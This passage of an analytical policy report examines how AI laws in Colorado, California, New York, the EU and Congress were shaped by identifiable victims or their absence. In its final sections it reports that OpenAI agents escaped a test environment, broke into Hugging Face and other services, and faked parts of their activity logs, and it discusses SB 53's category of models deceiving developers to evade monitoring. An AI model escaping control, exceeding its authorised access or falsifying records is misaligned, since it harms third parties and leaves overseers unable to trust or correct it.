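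In March 2026 Polis released a plan to remove the act's requirements for bias audits and detailed mitigation plans. On 9 April xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the act. Two weeks later the US Justice Department moved to join the suit on xAI's side. At both sides' request, a magistrate judge then suspended enforcement until the court could rule on xAI's motion. Rodriguez and a colleague introduced a replacement bill on 1 May. The Senate passed it 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on 14 May.

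The table compares what the two acts ask of a company that uses such software.

| Duty | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Take reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Yes | No |
| Complete an impact assessment | Yes | No |
| Check every year for discrimination | Yes | No |
| Report discrimination to the attorney general | Yes | No |
| Tell people that software is involved | Yes | Yes |
| Let people correct wrong data about themselves | Yes | Yes |
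| Offer human review of an adverse decision | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |

The surviving rights mostly help people who know they were refused and want to challenge the decision. Legislators dropped the duties that would have made companies examine their decisions as a whole, which is usually the only way to find a small bias. A human reviewing one rejected application can correct a misread qualification, but cannot tell from it that the software rejects older people slightly more often.

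Discrimination remains illegal under Colorado's other laws, and the new act still applies broadly. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that the act covers software that merely ranks candidates for a recruiter, whereas California's new rules apply only when software substantially replaces human judgement. But Colorado's act excludes technologies used to prevent fraud, so a program like Michigan's MiDAS might fall outside it.

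As of late 2026, the new act was due to take effect on 1 January 2027, provided the attorney general finished the rules in time. The attorney general's office had promised to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that companies could not rely on such a vague promise, and asked for at least a year to prepare. The promise has a different drawback for people who want the law enforced, because a company may not know that its software puts some applicants at a disadvantage.

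The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) gives the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it will need two-fifths of one extra post. The act gives individuals no new right to sue, so enforcement across the state will depend on that part-time position and whatever other staff the department can spare.

### Whether a victim would have saved the act

In spring 2026, Colorado's senators replaced the AI Act, which had no known victim, and made a chatbot bill with a known victim stricter. Senator Kyle Mullica proposed an amendment to the chatbot bill that would make chatbots shut down sexually explicit conversations, and it passed. According to the Miami Herald, he cited the death of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old whose mother, Cynthia Montoya, lives in his district. Montoya says a chatbot groomed her daughter and did nothing when Juliana told it of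 suicidal thoughts.

The comparison is only suggestive, because the chatbot bill protected children and affected few companies, while the 2024 act could reach almost any large employer, bank or landlord. Peralta's family also did not get the law they wanted through her story, and Montoya testified against the bill.

The act's cost and vagueness are a simpler explanation. Critics complained about both before it passed, and even some supporters agreed that it needed work. A company could not know in advance how much care a court would consider reasonable. Senator Kevin Van Winkle, who voted against the bill in committee, doubted that legislators could settle even basic definitions, such as that of artificial intelligence, in the 13 days left in the session.

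Federal pressure also played a part, though it came late. Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) notes that a presidential order of December 2025 had singled out Colorado's law, and describes the replacement as a likely response to this and other federal pressure. But Polis had asked for changes in May 2024, under a different president, and legislators had already postponed the act once before the order. The lawsuit doesn't explain why the audits were dropped, because Polis had proposed removing them the month before the lawsuit. It may explain why a bill not yet introduced in late April was law by mid-May, although Brianna Titone, one of the act's original sponsors, said that waiting until the end of a session was normal for a subject this complex.

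The Justice Department (2026) argued in a statement on the case that the act was unconstitutional because it made companies prevent unintentional "disparate impact", the legal term for a practice that looks neutral but produces worse results for one group. A small bias in a screening tool usually shows up only as a disparate impact, so a court that accepted this argument would make it very hard for any state to regulate this kind of diffuse harm. Colorado repealed the act before any court ruled on the argument, and EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* suggests that the repeal may have left xAI with little to sue over.

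Groups that might have defended the 2024 act mostly accepted its replacement. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026) lists 23 witnesses at the Senate hearing. Twelve supported the new bill, ten wanted amendments and none opposed it. The supporters included the ACLU of Colorado and a disability rights coalition. They may have preferred a modest law that would take effect to a stronger one that a federal court might block.

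A named victim would have made the change more awkward, because legislators would have had to explain to someone who had lost a job to bias why companies no longer needed to look for it. But a victim might not have prevented the change, since California's governor vetoed the state's stricter chatbot bill even after two boys had died. The lack of a victim probably made Colorado's act politically easier to weaken, while legislators' reasons for weakening it were cost, vague duties and the threat from Washington.

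### How 10,000 lost interviews stay hidden

In *Beyond the Individual* (2021), the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha distinguishes individual, collective and societal harm from AI. Individual harm falls on a particular person, as when Detroit police arrested Robert Williams. Collective harm falls on a group of people who share a trait, such as older applicants whom a hiring program scores too low. Societal harm is damage to an interest that everyone shares. If software manipulates enough voters to distort an election, even citizens who never saw its messages get a government the country would not otherwise have chosen.

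People who do not know about a harm, or who each lose very little, seldom challenge it. Smuha adds that some of them may even be better off because of the system that causes it.

A large collective harm can escape notice. Suppose many employers use the same screening tool, and it lowers one group's chance of an interview from 10% to 9%. If members of that group send a million applications, they get 10,000 fewer interviews.

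No applicant can show that bias caused their rejection. The tool rejects 910,000 of the group's applications, but 900,000 of those would have failed anyway, so the chance that bias caused any particular rejection is about 1.1%. A civil claim normally requires a probability above 50%. Applicants wouldn't notice the effect in their own results either. Someone who sends 50 applications can expect 4.5 interviews instead of 5, and chance alone commonly moves that number by two in either direction.

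An employer could easily miss the bias too. If one firm receives 1,000 applications from this group and 1,000 from everyone else, it would on average interview 90 people from the first and 100 from the second. With a fair tool, chance would produce a gap of at least ten in either direction nearly half the time. The biased tool would also pass a rule of thumb that US regulators adopted in 1978. They generally suspect discrimination if a group's success rate is below four-fifths of the most successful group's, and here it is nine-tenths.

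The company that sells the tool can detect a one-point gap more easily. With a million applications from each group, it could rule out chance as the cause, provided it knew each applicant's group. But it has little reason to look unless a law requires it to or a customer asks.

The calculation assumes that the tool spreads its errors evenly. If it gives the same person the same low score at every firm, far fewer people will lose the 10,000 interviews, and some of them may be rejected everywhere. They would lose enough to notice, though they might well blame themselves or the job market.

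### What courts count as an injury

Even people who can identify an error in their own records may be unable to sue over it. The credit reporting company TransUnion sold a service that checked consumers' names against a government list of suspected terrorists, drug traffickers and others with whom American businesses may not deal. It compared only first and last names, so it flagged many innocent people. In 2011 a California dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because his credit report flagged him as a match.

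Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with false alerts in their files, and a jury awarded them more than $60 million. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that only the 1,853 people whose reports TransUnion had sent to businesses during the period the case covered could sue for damages over the alerts. The other 6,332 people had the same kind of error in their files, but the majority compared those errors to a defamatory letter that its author leaves in a drawer. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting, argued that Congress had given each of them a right to accurate handling of their data, and that violating a person's legal right was injury enough.

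The ruling makes private lawsuits a poor way to prevent harm. The 6,332 people faced a risk that a lender would see the alert, but the Court held that an unrealized risk does not by itself entitle anyone to damages. Such a risk can still support a request for a court order to stop the practice. State courts also remain free to set their own rules on who may sue.

Derek Mobley brought a harm spread over many people to court when he sued the software company Workday in 2023 for discrimination by race, age and disability. Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied, which suggested that no human had read his application.

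His record would be weak evidence by itself, because someone with a 3% chance of success at each attempt has about a 5% chance of failing 100 times in a row even without discrimination. The lawsuit matters more than the record because a plaintiff whose case survives the early stages can ask the company for internal data, which might reveal a pattern that no applicant could find alone.

In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let Mobley proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as an agent of the employers who used its software. Plaintiffs can therefore challenge the tool's effects across many employers in one case, instead of suing each firm over a gap too small to distinguish from chance. In May 2025 Lin let the age claim go forward provisionally as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over could join. Workday had told the court that employers using its software had rejected 1.1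 billion applications during the period, and warned that the group could contain hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that the alleged scale of the discrimination was no reason to keep those people from hearing about the case.

Lin also addressed the problem that no applicant can prove which interview they lost. She considered the applicants alike in the way that mattered, because the software had allegedly made all of them compete on unequal terms. On this view, the worse chance is itself the injury, so every member of the group suffers it, including those who would not have got the job anyway.

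Workday denies that its software discriminates, and the order did not decide whether it does. A court can also break up a collective action later if its members have too little in common. Still, *Mobley v. Workday* shows that an identified victim need not draw attention away from statistical victims. Mobley met the court's need for a named plaintiff who had been rejected, and his claim could cover more people than any other case in this field.

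### What incident databases record

Officials who want to know which AI harms are most common may consult an incident database, such as the AI Incident Database. It includes both actual harms and near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not. It relies on press reports, so it leaves out harms that don't interest journalists.

*From Incidents to Insights* examined all 962 incidents in the database in March 2025 and their 4,743 news reports. Some incidents had a single report, while one had 58. Only 48 incidents, or 5%, had a tagged public response from an organisation or person involved. Many incidents involving large technology companies drew little or no formal response, although the researchers had expected a known culprit to make accountability more likely. Deepfakes whose makers nobody could identify seemed to provoke the strongest demands for legislation.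 The researchers also found tentative evidence that harmed organisations received more substantial responses than harmed individual users.

The researchers acknowledge that these patterns describe what the press covered and what editors added. The 48 responses are also too few for firm conclusions. The database has no natural way to represent the size of a harm spread over many people. A wrongful arrest counts as one incident. The screening tool that deprived applicants of 10,000 interviews would also count as one if a lawsuit or an audit exposed it, and would otherwise not be counted.

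*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating incident counts the way health agencies treat reports of disease. Reports can rise because a technology has become more dangerous, because more people are using it, or because journalists have become more interested in it. Press-based databases contain too many high-profile cases and too few minor ones, so a single story that many outlets repeat can look like a trend.

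Abraham and colleagues cite an example from the AI Incident Database itself. A post on its blog stated that deepfake fraud had become "a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian reported that such fraud was happening on an industrial scale and attributed this to a "study".

They recommend correcting the counts for reporting delays, usage and media attention. A panel of experts would then place each type of harm in one of six phases, from no evidence of any incident, through rapid growth, to rare and under control. The corrections alone were not reliable enough to determine the phase. Self-driving cars make a good test because California requires companies to report every collision and the distance their test cars travel. The incident database had only 75 incidents involving self-driving cars over more than ten years, with none in more than half of the months and an average reporting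 delay of 170 days.

Experts could do much less with hiring software, because nobody has to publish how many people it screens or how many from each group it rejects. A biased screening tool could stay in the first of the six phases for years, since that phase means only that nobody has found evidence of harm. States are starting to require developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, to report serious incidents. In hiring, Colorado's 2024 act would have made employers look for discrimination every year and report what they found to the attorney general. The 2026 act requires them to keep records for three years, but only enough to show that they gave people the required notices, corrections and reviews.

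## Laws on catastrophic AI risk that passed without a victim

Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have written rules about AI disasters that have not happened. They had no victims to cite, not even unidentified ones like the applicants rejected by a biased hiring tool. These laws are the best evidence against the idea that only a victim's story can produce regulation. But the California and New York laws are much weaker than the bills legislators first passed, and one possible reason is that nobody had been hurt.

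### The bill Newsom vetoed

In 2024 both chambers of California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, it applied mainly to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which meant either mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from events such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

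Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent such harm, hire outside auditors every year and keep the ability to shut a model down. They would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general. If a violation caused death, injury or damage to property, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations.

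Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom calling the bill's concerns "hypothetical", and that some technology executives dismissed them as "science fiction". Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not "afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action". But he wrote that any California-only approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". He also objected that the bill regulated models by size, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it set strict standards for even the most basic uses of a large model. Senator Scott Wiener replied that leading AI experts had helped write the bill, and he rejected any suggestion that it lacked evidence.

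Newsom's demand is much harder to meet for a catastrophe than for a wrongful arrest. One such arrest proves that a false match can put an innocent person in jail. Before a catastrophe, the evidence consists of laboratory tests, forecasts and expert judgement, which critics can dispute.

### What SB 53 requires

Wiener introduced a new bill, SB 53, in January 2025, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. It took effect on 1 January 2026. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes in a single incident. One is the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, and the other is more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also have done at least one of these things:

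- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

The words "single incident" leave out some very large harms. If AI agents stole $10,000 from each of 200,000 people in separate frauds, the victims would lose $2 billion in total, but a developer could argue that no one incident came close to the threshold.

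Most of the act's duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they test for dangerous capabilities and what they do when they find them. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments. They must also send the state summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The act forbids misleading statements about these risks and protects employees who report dangers.

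Only the attorney general can enforce the developers' duties, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. That is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for even the smallest company subject to it.

Enforcement has been slow to start. In August 2026 Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including for the danger of losing control of a model (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

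The attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over a cyberattack by its AI agents. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), he sued under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The unfair competition law carries a penalty of $2,500 per violation, so Bonta would have to prove 400 violations to match one maximum penalty of $1 million under SB 53. But a court can order OpenAI to change its practices under the older laws, whereas the attorney general can seek only money under SB 53.

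### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025. The original text, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), prohibited developers from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage. It also required developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

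New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". On 27 March 2026 she signed a replacement, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which copies the definition of catastrophic risk and most of the duties from California's law. The replacement drops the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models and lowers the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

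New York kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, while California allows 15 days. Both states require developers to tell the authorities within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York also created an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The office can write detailed rules, and large developers must pay its running costs. The replacement law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so the office had nothing to enforce as of December 2026. Illinois has also enacted a law based on safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

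### The EU's duties for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act covers "systemic risk", meaning dangers that are specific to the most capable general-purpose models and could spread widely, affecting public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths. The act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers must test these models, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

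A code of practice from July 2025 gives the details. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in another way that they comply with the act. The code singles out four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; sophisticated cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's behaviour (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2026).

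The code requires companies to plan for harm that their models cannot yet cause. Companies sort their models into tiers by how dangerous their capabilities are, and at least one tier must describe capabilities that no current model has. Each company must also estimate when it will build a model that goes beyond its highest tier.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Fines under the EU's AI Act can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties began to apply to new models in August 2025, but the act lets the European Commission fine these companies only from August 2026.

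### What took the place of a victim

SB 53 opens with the legislature's reasons for passing it. The legislature cites an expert report, testimony at its hearings and the safety policies that AI companies had already written, but no case of a person who had suffered harm.

Newsom had commissioned the expert report after vetoing SB 1047. Published in June 2025, it accepted modelling, adversarial testing and the history of other industries as evidence, so legislators did not have to wait until someone was hurt. It also proposed a "trust but verify" approach. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that companies would design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies would check their claims. It adds that SB 53 is partly a way to collect evidence for later laws, because legislators may lock in bad rules if they act too early and may act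 too late if they wait.

About three weeks after the report, Senator Scott Wiener rewrote SB 53 to follow its recommendations, according to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Wiener is a clear example of Kingdon's policy entrepreneur, because he had a solution ready before the report gave him a chance to pass it. The governor could hardly say that a bill based on his own experts' advice lacked evidence.

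The companies' safety policies made SB 53 easier to obey. The legislature noted that the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported enough. The law therefore required large developers to do what many of them already did, much as Michigan's law on unemployment fraud wrote an agency's existing practice into statute. Some companies had been willing to accept stricter requirements. Crowell's *Gov. Newsom Vetoes AI Bill but Leaves the Door Open* lists the AI company Anthropic among the supporters of SB 1047, and Meta and OpenAI among its opponents.

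For these laws, imagined scenarios partly took the place of a real case. A legislator who wants to regulate face matches can describe what happened to Robert Williams, whereas SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by what a model might do. Governments with very different politics have worried about similar scenarios. Zhang and colleagues report that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, although China's binding rules on AI still deal mainly with content and security.

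Cases of individual harm may still have helped SB 53 indirectly. California's legislators passed it in the same month as SB 243, the law on companion chatbots, and weeks after Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI. Some legislators may have felt more pressure to regulate AI companies in general. But Wiener had rewritten the bill before that lawsuit, and its provisions don't concern teenagers or suicide.

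### Why the laws that passed are weaker

The table compares the vetoed bill with SB 53 and the two versions of New York's law.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act, original text (2025) | RAISE Act, replacement (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | Mass casualties | More than 50 | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Damage | $500 million or more | Over $1 billion | $1 billion or more | Over $1 billion |
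| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training, then 30% | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

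Without a victim, the sponsors had no case to point to when critics called the danger hypothetical. But four of Newsom's decisions suggest that this was not the main reason for the weaker laws. He vetoed two strict bills: SB 1047, which had no victim, and AB 1064, a chatbot bill whose supporters could cite two boys who had died. He signed two milder bills: SB 53, which had no victim, and SB 243, whose supporters could cite the same two boys. His decisions depended on how strict the bill was, whether or not it had a victim. Four decisions by one governor are a small sample, but they are unusually easy to compare.

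His objection to regulating models by size does not explain the difference between SB 1047 and SB 53 either, because SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The main change was that SB 53 would cost companies less. Its requirements were also reduced while it was before the legislature. In July 2025 the bill still required outside audits starting in 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but the final act does not. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the law to lobbying by the technology industry.

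Federal opposition is a likelier influence on New York's law than on California's. President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws in December 2025, more than two months after Newsom signed SB 53. Hochul signed the RAISE Act the same month as the order, so she may have wanted a law that the federal government was less likely to challenge. DWT nevertheless warns that both states' laws could be prime targets. Hochul also had a simpler reason to copy California, because companies could then follow much the same rules in both states.

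In summer 2026 it became much harder to argue that the danger was hypothetical. OpenAI disclosed in July that its AI agents had escaped from a test and hacked another company, Hugging Face. By August OpenAI was asking California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September Newsom ordered new safety rules that revive parts of SB 1047 (CalMatters, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). In November his office announced the next steps towards mandatory standards (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). The hack had not killed or injured anyone. Newsom and OpenAI seem to have needed evidence that the danger was real, but such evidence doesn't require a human victim.

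### SB 53 beside SB 243

Newsom signed SB 53 two weeks before SB 243. Both laws let companies write their own safety plans, and neither SB 53's framework nor SB 243's suicide protocol has to achieve any minimum level of safety. This similarity is evidence against the idea that victims make laws stronger. Under SB 53, a large developer can face a penalty for breaking its own framework, which gives companies a reason to promise as little as they can.

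The clearest difference is that SB 243 lets injured people sue, whereas SB 53 gives people hurt in a catastrophe no new right to compensation, and New York's law states explicitly that it creates none. At SB 243's minimum of $1,000 per violation, a thousand people with one violation each could claim $1 million, as much as the attorney general could recover for a developer's failure to report a disaster.

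This difference may exist partly because Megan Garcia could tell legislators how hard it was to hold a company responsible for her son's death, while nobody could testify as a future victim of a catastrophe. An individual right to sue would also do less good after a catastrophe, because the company might be unable to pay. The main purpose of SB 53 is to reveal the danger while there is still time to prevent the harm.

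### Reporting an incident before anyone is hurt

A law that aims to prevent a catastrophe has to specify which earlier events a company must report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) divides the path to harm into four stages. For example, a flaw in a model that lets users obtain instructions for making a virus is a hazard. Once the company releases the model, the hazard becomes a situation in which someone could exploit the flaw. If a user gets the instructions but the police arrest him before he makes anything, that is a near miss. If he releases the virus, that is a harm event.

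Requiring companies to report every hazard would give officials far more reports than they could read, but if companies had to report only events that caused harm, officials would not learn of a flaw until people had died. Wei and Heim found in July 2025 that experts had not agreed on a definition of an AI incident, and that only China and the EU had made reporting compulsory for general-purpose AI.

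The AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, which include a death, serious damage to someone's health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A near miss does not meet this definition. The code of practice goes somewhat further by including serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of a model, which may not have hurt anyone yet.

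SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident", and three of them require actual harm:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

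Late amendments in September 2025 had narrowed some of these categories to incidents that cause harm, according to a second analysis by the California State Assembly.

The Hugging Face hack was an early test of this definition. An official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told legislators in August 2026 that the hack "did not meet the threshold". The first three categories clearly did not apply, because the hack caused no deaths or injuries and far less than $1 billion of damage. Whether the fourth applied is less clear. Mission Local reports that investigators found the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. This happened during a cybersecurity test, but a test of hacking skill is not obviously designed to provoke deception. For the fourth category to apply, OpenAI would also have had to accept that the episode showed a materially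 greater risk of catastrophe.

New York's original bill would probably have covered the hack. It counted a model acting without a user's request, or a critical failure of technical controls, as a safety incident when the event gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. If Hochul had kept that text, it would have been in force by spring 2026. Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the hack too. That bill's definition of a safety incident also included failures of controls.

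A broader definition would only partly solve the problem, because the company usually knows the most about an incident and decides whether it fits. Wei and Heim point out that governments want reports both to learn from mistakes and to hold companies responsible, and that a single system rarely serves both purposes well. A developer that expects a report to lead to a lawsuit has a reason to read the definition narrowly. SB 53 keeps incident reports out of public records, and under the European code a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but neither provision stops a regulator from investigating.

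Aviation deals with this partly by offering many ways to report. The US Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary programmes for people such as pilots, air traffic controllers and technicians. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife are reported. California lets members of the public report AI incidents, but few outsiders can see what happens in a company's internal tests. From 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but the act does not require it to review the definition of a critical safety incident.

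## The 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, which had no human victim

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They took data and got into accounts on other services, but nobody was visibly hurt. Politicians from both American parties were alarmed, but by early December Congress had not passed a law in response.

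### The first two months

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July and said it suspected an autonomous AI agent, but it did not know whose agent it was. On 21 July OpenAI said the agent was its own and called the event an "unprecedented cyber incident", as Fatimah reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026). A week later OpenAI said its models had also compromised accounts at other companies.

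Calls for an inquiry followed quickly. On 30 July Branch (2026), who works for the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, urged Congress to hold immediate hearings and obtain the technical findings. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* also complained that the incident had not yet prompted much oversight from Congress or the White House. The next day the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity wrote to OpenAI to ask for a briefing (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). On 3 August fifteen Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the incident, according to the essay *What Makes a Warning Shot?*.

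More cases came to light in the meantime. Anthropic searched its records and found three incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that agents running on an OpenAI model had twice interacted with real outside accounts or services without permission during the institute's tests. The same day, OpenAI published a report describing another case, at a company that tests models on its behalf. Meta disclosed a case on 6 August.

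Twenty-nine House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions on 10 August and called for hearings, a full investigation and federal rules. One question in the letter, from the office of Rep. Casar (2026), is about what data the models accessed or exposed. Most of the others are about how OpenAI monitored its models, who had warned it, and how often similar incidents had happened without becoming public. The letter deals almost entirely with the risk of a worse event, whereas a letter about a wrongful arrest would have started with the person arrested.

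Congress then went into recess. Irwin (2026) noted in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* on 4 September that the Senate would be away for another ten days. The same day, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German website in May, and that the company had known for weeks without disclosing it.

### Which bills came before the incident

Two of the bills that people connect with the incident appeared on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, but at least one of them was mostly written already. The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a broader draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described that draft on 4 June, six weeks before anyone outside the companies knew of the hack.

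*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), a press release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, quotes six sponsors. Only Erin Houchin, a Republican from Indiana, refers directly to the incident, calling it "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors". The hack fell outside California's reporting duty, but the bill would probably have covered it, because the bill required developers to report a loss of control over a model even if nobody was hurt.

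The other bill of 23 July, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow them or shut them down. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) presents the bill as a response to the incident. The idea was at least two years old, since California's vetoed SB 1047 had contained a similar requirement.

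| Bill | First public version | Connection with the incident | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | 4 June, within a larger draft | One sponsor cited it in July | Revised by its sponsor |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 23 July | Introduced two days after OpenAI's announcement | Not law |
| SAFE AI Act | 19 November, as an outline | Two sponsors cited recent incidents | Discussion draft |
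| MONITOR Act | 3 December | Its sponsor had cited rogue agents in September | Just introduced |

The clearest sign that the incident affected a bill's content came in August. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the act's sponsors, wanted to add language on containing models because of what had happened at Hugging Face.

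The SAFE AI Act followed the incident, and its sponsors cited the incident to argue for it. In the announcement by the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs complains that companies write their own rules while their models "hack other companies' systems". The bill would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties like Hugging Face.

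The incident's role in the MONITOR Act is less clear. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the bill on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) called the loss of control over "rogue collusive AI agents" a harbinger of worse threats. But he also wrote that he had spent four years learning about AI from experts and companies, and had heard warnings about human extinction for years.

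*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system to evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act is the strictest on releases and would require developers to get approval before each one. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding safety standards.

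None of the three would override stronger state laws. This is a large change from June, when the Great American AI Act would have suspended state laws for three years, and from July, when the FRONTIER Act's sponsors still wanted a single national standard. The incident may have made it harder to defend a federal law that weakened state ones, but critics had attacked weakening state laws on its merits. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal framework so far but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed its effect on state laws.

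### Whether a hospital would have forced Congress to act

In August some advocates of AI regulation argued that the incident had led to so little because the victim was another AI company. In their view, governments adopt costly rules when enough people experience a problem themselves, and most people thought this break-in was a matter for the two companies. If the agents had broken into a hospital or an airport, the victim would probably have sued, the story would have stayed in the news for months, and people who missed operations or flights would have wanted something done. Advocates also pointed to a bill that would make companies screen orders for synthetic DNA, so that nobody could buy the parts of a dangerous virus. The industry supports the idea, but the bill had spent seven months in committee, and no recent attack had made it urgent.

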